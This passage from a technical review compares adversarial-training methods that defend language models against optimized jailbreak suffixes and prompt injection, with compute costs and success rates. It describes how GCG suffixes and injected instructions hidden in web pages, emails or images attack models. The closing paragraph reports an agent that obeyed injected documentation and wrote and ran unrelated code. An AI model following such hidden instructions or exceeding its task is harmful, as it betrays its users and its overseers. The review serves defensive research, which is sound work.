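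CAT took less than 17 minutes per model and reduced GCG success on every one, but all the models became less useful. Mistral's utility fell from 91.0% to 15.8%. The penalty increased training time by 9% to 36%.

ER-CAT did much better than CAT on Vicuna, where it kept most of the utility, although its attack success rate was about four points higher. The penalty may not be the reason, because Fu and Wang also lowered the weight of the adversarial loss from 0.5 to 0.1, which should preserve utility by itself. They varied the strength of the penalty between 0.2 and 1.0 and saw no consistent trend, but they did not report a run with the lower weight and no penalty.

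### Compute and robustness compared

He and colleagues compare text, embedding and activation attacks on the same classifiers. With K attack steps, their compute formulas amount to:

- 2K + 4 units for CAT, which trains only a small add-on to the model and so needs almost no weight gradients;
- K(1 + ρ) + 7 units for LAT, which trains all the weights on both the clean and the attacked input, and includes an extra forward pass to read the shape of the activations;
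- for R2D2, the compute for the whole search divided among the training examples, plus the ordinary training.

The next table gives their results on IMDB, a collection of film reviews that the model labels positive or negative. Compute is in 10¹² operations per 512-token training example. LAT-ReFT is their own method.

| Training method | Llama-3.1-8B, compute | Llama-3.1-8B, GCG success | Qwen-2.5-3B, compute | Qwen-2.5-3B, GCG success | Pythia-1.4B, compute | Pythia-1.4B, GCG success |
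|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 97% | – | 99% | – | 97% |
| R2D2 (text) | 3,750 | 58% | 331 | 35% | 162 | 19% |
| CAT (embeddings) | 185 | 8% | 76 | 35% | 32 | 19% |
| LAT (activations) | 167 | 2% | 66 | 10% | 29 | 14% |
| LAT-ReFT with surrogate | 140 | 15% | 39 | 26% | 20 | 33% |

LAT was the most robust method on all three models and used between a twentieth and a fifth of R2D2's compute. It used less compute than CAT only because it took eight attack steps instead of ten. At eight steps, CAT would use 20 units of compute on Llama, compared with about 22 for LAT. R2D2 ran for only four to seven rounds, and He et al. note that more rounds might have improved it.

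The test attack ran for only ten rounds of GCG on 100 examples, and it missed some weaknesses. GCG succeeded 26% of the time against Qwen trained with LAT-ReFT, but RandomToken, which tries up to 500 random suffixes and uses no gradient, succeeded 38% of the time. The GCG figures may therefore overstate robustness, as PGD figures sometimes do for images.

LAT did far worse on PasswordMatch, where the model checks whether two strings are the same. These inputs are 12 to 20 tokens long, so a ten-token suffix is a large change. On Pythia-1.4B, GCG succeeded 92% of the time without adversarial training, 88% after LAT, 52% after LAT-ReFT and 4% after R2D2, which trained on real suffixes. On EnronSpam, a set of longer emails, the rates were 29% after LAT, 11% after R2D2 and 8% after LAT-ReFT. Training with a continuous attack can therefore replace training with a text attack on some tasks but barely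 help on others.

### Reducing the compute for latent training

LAT-ReFT saves compute on both the weight update and the attack. It freezes the model and trains a small correction to the activations at one layer, with at most 0.02% as many parameters as the model. For the attack, it runs PGD on a surrogate, a copy of the model without a quarter of the neurons in its feed-forward blocks, and applies the resulting perturbation to the full model. If the surrogate takes a fraction s of the full model's compute and ρ_c is the fraction of layers after the correction, an update takes about

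s · K(1 + ρ) + 2 + 2ρ_c units

The results depended heavily on which neurons were removed and how many. He et al. score each neuron by its activation multiplied by the loss gradient and remove the lowest-scoring ones. On Pythia and IMDB, GCG success after training was 26% with the full model as the surrogate and 33% with a quarter of the neurons removed by score. It rose to 95% when a quarter were removed at random and 89% when half were removed by score. In those two cases, the perturbations no longer worked on the full model, so training on them did almost nothing to make it more robust.

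The estimated compute saving compared with LAT was 16% on Llama, 41% on Qwen and 31% on Pythia. The Llama figure may be too low, because the paper's formula gives 140 × 10¹² operations only if the surrogate keeps all its neurons, and about 120 × 10¹² if it loses a quarter of them. On Qwen, part of the saving comes from attacking layer 18 of 36 instead of layer 8, which cuts the compute per attack step from 1.75 units to 1.47.

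Measured time per step was 32% lower with LAT-ReFT than with LAT on Pythia, and 13% lower on Qwen. Peak memory fell more, from 25.4 GB to 11.0 GB on Pythia and from 56.4 GB to 14.8 GB on Qwen. LAT-ReFT may therefore be most useful to someone whose graphics card has too little memory for LAT.

### Model size and attack strength

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, trained classifiers of many sizes from two open model families, Pythia and Qwen2.5. Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably more robust. On IMDB, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the 12-billion-parameter one. On spam detection, however, it succeeded more often against a 6.7-billion-parameter model than against a 124-million-parameter one.

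Howe and colleagues found that, with adversarial training, larger models needed fewer examples but more compute than smaller ones to become equally robust. When attacker and defender both doubled their compute, attack success rose. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and the researchers suggest that it could eventually reverse.

Canale used the published data from these runs to measure how the required compute grows, so the two studies are not independent. The data cover eight Pythia classifiers with 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. In each round of training, GCG attacked 200 examples, and the model then trained on a mix of 1,000 clean and attacked examples. The smallest model trained for 60 rounds and the largest for 5, to keep total compute similar. The number of attack iterations rose from 8 to 64 during each run.

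If each iteration tests 128 candidates, as in the version of GCG described above, the search takes about 208,000 units in a round with 8 iterations and 1.7 million in a round with 64. Training on the 1,000 examples takes 3,000 units. The compute used in a round therefore depends almost entirely on the number of attack iterations.

Canale calculated the total compute, including the search, needed to reduce the success rate of a 128-iteration GCG attack to 10%. On spam detection, this compute grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78). The largest model had about 340 times as many parameters as the smallest but needed about 33 times as much compute. As a share of pretraining compute, the requirement fell from about 0.3% to 0.03%. The exponents for three other tasks were between 0.35 and 0.49.

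This agrees with the finding that larger models need more compute for adversarial training. However, the training schedule changed with model size. The largest model reached 64-iteration attacks within five rounds, while the smallest spent dozens of rounds on weaker ones. This may have inflated the compute small models needed and so lowered the exponent. The four smallest models shared a schedule, but the interval for their exponent of 0.25 runs from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to settle the question.

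The same data include models trained on the weaker RandomToken attack. In these runs, no amount of RandomToken training matched training on GCG. None of these models, at any size, reached the 10% target against GCG on any of the four tasks, and GCG's lowest success rates against them were between 15% and 35%.

### Three positions for a continuous attack

Chen and colleagues study prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material a model reads for its user, such as a web page or an email. The training attack changes only this untrusted material, much as a masked attack changes only part of an image. Unlike an irrelevant image background, this material often contains information the model needs.

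To avoid searching for text, they tried adding ten adjustable embeddings to each injected instruction. These started as the embeddings of common words such as "the" and "of". The attack then adjusted them for five or ten steps to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct more likely to obey the injection. The weight update used DPO, a loss that makes a preferred response more likely relative to a rejected one. They compared three positions for the embeddings:

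- scattered among random gaps in the injection;
- together at a boundary between sentences;
- together at the end of the injection.

In the next table, static text means training on fixed injections with no search. MMLU-Pro tests general knowledge and GSM8K tests school mathematics.

| Training attack | Steps | Attack success | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98.1% | 46.5% | 82.9% |
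| Static text | – | 1.8% | 46.7% | 84.4% |
| Random gaps | 5 | 7.0% | 45.3% | 82.6% |
| Random gaps | 10 | 4.4% | 40.4% | 79.8% |
| Sentence boundary | 5 | 3.3% | 45.2% | 83.0% |
| Sentence boundary | 10 | 2.2% | 25.9% | 69.7% |
| End of injection | 5 | 4.4% | 46.7% | 83.5% |
| End of injection | 10 | 2.2% | 38.9% | 80.4% |

Training with ten attack steps led to lower attack success than training with five at every position, but all six results were worse than training on static text. The extra steps also reduced accuracy on ordinary tasks, most of all at sentence boundaries. Scattering the embeddings gave the weakest protection for either number of steps.

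The test used fixed injection templates, which may favour a model trained on fixed text. Static training offers little protection against an attacker who adapts. In another test, a search with up to 800 attempts per example succeeded 89.1% of the time against the statically trained model. Chen and colleagues report no such test for the continuous variants, so those variants might compare better under stronger attacks.

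They chose a text search for their main method, in which one language model proposes new wordings and another scores them, for 240 attempts per training example. Training on these attacks reduced the success rate of the 800-attempt attack, which uses a different search, from 89.1% to 29.2%. Replacing DPO with their own loss, SecPO, reduced it further to 12.3%. DPO keeps the model close to the original model's behaviour on the text containing the injection, whereas SecPO's reference is the original model's behaviour on the text without it.

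Training took 18 hours on 16 GPUs, or 288 GPU-hours, not counting the two attack models, which ran on a commercial service. Chen and colleagues then reused the stored attacks to train Qwen3.6-27B, which took 56 GPU-hours. Attack success was 93.7% with static training, 60.9% with DPO and 13.3% with SecPO. Someone with a small budget can therefore train on published attacks without running a search, though the benefit may depend heavily on the loss function.

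### Training on short suffixes

A longer suffix gives an attacker more tokens to work with, but takes longer to find. GCG changes one token per iteration, so changing every token of a 120-token suffix takes at least 120 iterations, compared with 20 for a 20-token suffix.

Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, argue that training on short suffixes can be enough. They analyse linear transformers on regression problems, as in the later theory of continuous training. The attacker perturbs M_train examples at the end of the input during training and M_test at test time. Their bound on the error grows with

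√M_test / M_train

If the test suffix becomes four times as long, the training suffix only has to double to keep this ratio constant. The ratio is 0.55 for 20 training tokens and 120 test tokens, and also for 40 and 480.

They then trained five chat models on GCG suffixes of different lengths. Attack success rose with the same ratio, as the theory suggests. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced the success of attacks with up to 120 tokens by at least 30% in every experiment. This saves considerable search compute, but a 30% reduction can still leave many attacks successful. The square-root rule describes how robustness changes with length and does not guarantee a particular success rate.

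### Layers and token positions in latent training

The best evidence on token positions in latent training comes from He and colleagues. They varied how many tokens at the end of the input the method covered, using Pythia on IMDB. GCG's success rate fell from 61% when the method covered only the last token to 26% when it covered the last 20. This setting determines both which activations the training attack may perturb and which ones the correction adjusts, so the test does not show which of the two changes reduced GCG's success.

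Their explanation is that the classifier's answer comes from the last token, but attention brings in information from earlier tokens. Correcting only the last token leaves perturbations at the other tokens, and the next layer can carry them back to the last token. They prove a lower bound on this leakage and an upper bound for a correction that covers every attacked token. Preliminary tests suggest that covering the end of the input also helps when the attacker adds tokens at the beginning or in the middle.

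They report how results vary by layer only for the correction, which worked much better early or in the middle of the network than near the end, where the perturbation had already passed through most layers. For the attack, they searched over layers and radii and kept the combination that worked best for ordinary LAT, but they don't give success rates for the other layers they tried. The chosen layer was 4 on Llama and Pythia and 8 on Qwen, all in the first quarter of the network. Attacking an early layer takes more compute because the backward pass has farther to go, so a limited budget could favour a somewhat later layer.

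### Evidence about what the models rely on

Nearly all these results concern attack success rather than the features a model relies on. None of the studies ran a text equivalent of swapping an image's background, such as changing a misleading word while keeping the correct label the same. He and colleagues identify neurons that help the attack, but this does not show which words the classifier uses. Their RandomToken result suggests that a shortcut remained, because random suffixes seemed to exploit the Qwen classifier's tendency to label negative reviews as positive, which GCG had not fully exposed. Fu and Wang cite a 2025 theory paper by Kumano and colleagues in which adversarially pretrained transformers focus more on robust features, but their own experiments do not measure this.

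The prompt-injection results come closest to showing a change in how a model uses its input. On AgentDyn, a test in which an agent must act on information it finds, Qwen3.6-27B completed 71.7% of harmless tasks both before and after SecPO training, while the success rate of injected instructions fell from 22.0% to zero. The model could still use the untrusted material while ignoring commands hidden in it. The effect extended to images, although training had used only text. Attacks using instructions written on images succeeded 80% to 100% of the time against the original model, depending on the attacker's goal, and never against the trained one.

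The training thus seems to have changed how the model treats hidden instructions in general, not only how it responds to particular wordings. Some attacks still worked, however, and Chen and colleagues found that many of these presented an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task. In one case, according to a project's documentation, its tests would pass only if the agent wrote and ran an unrelated piece of code. The agent did so while also completing the user's task.
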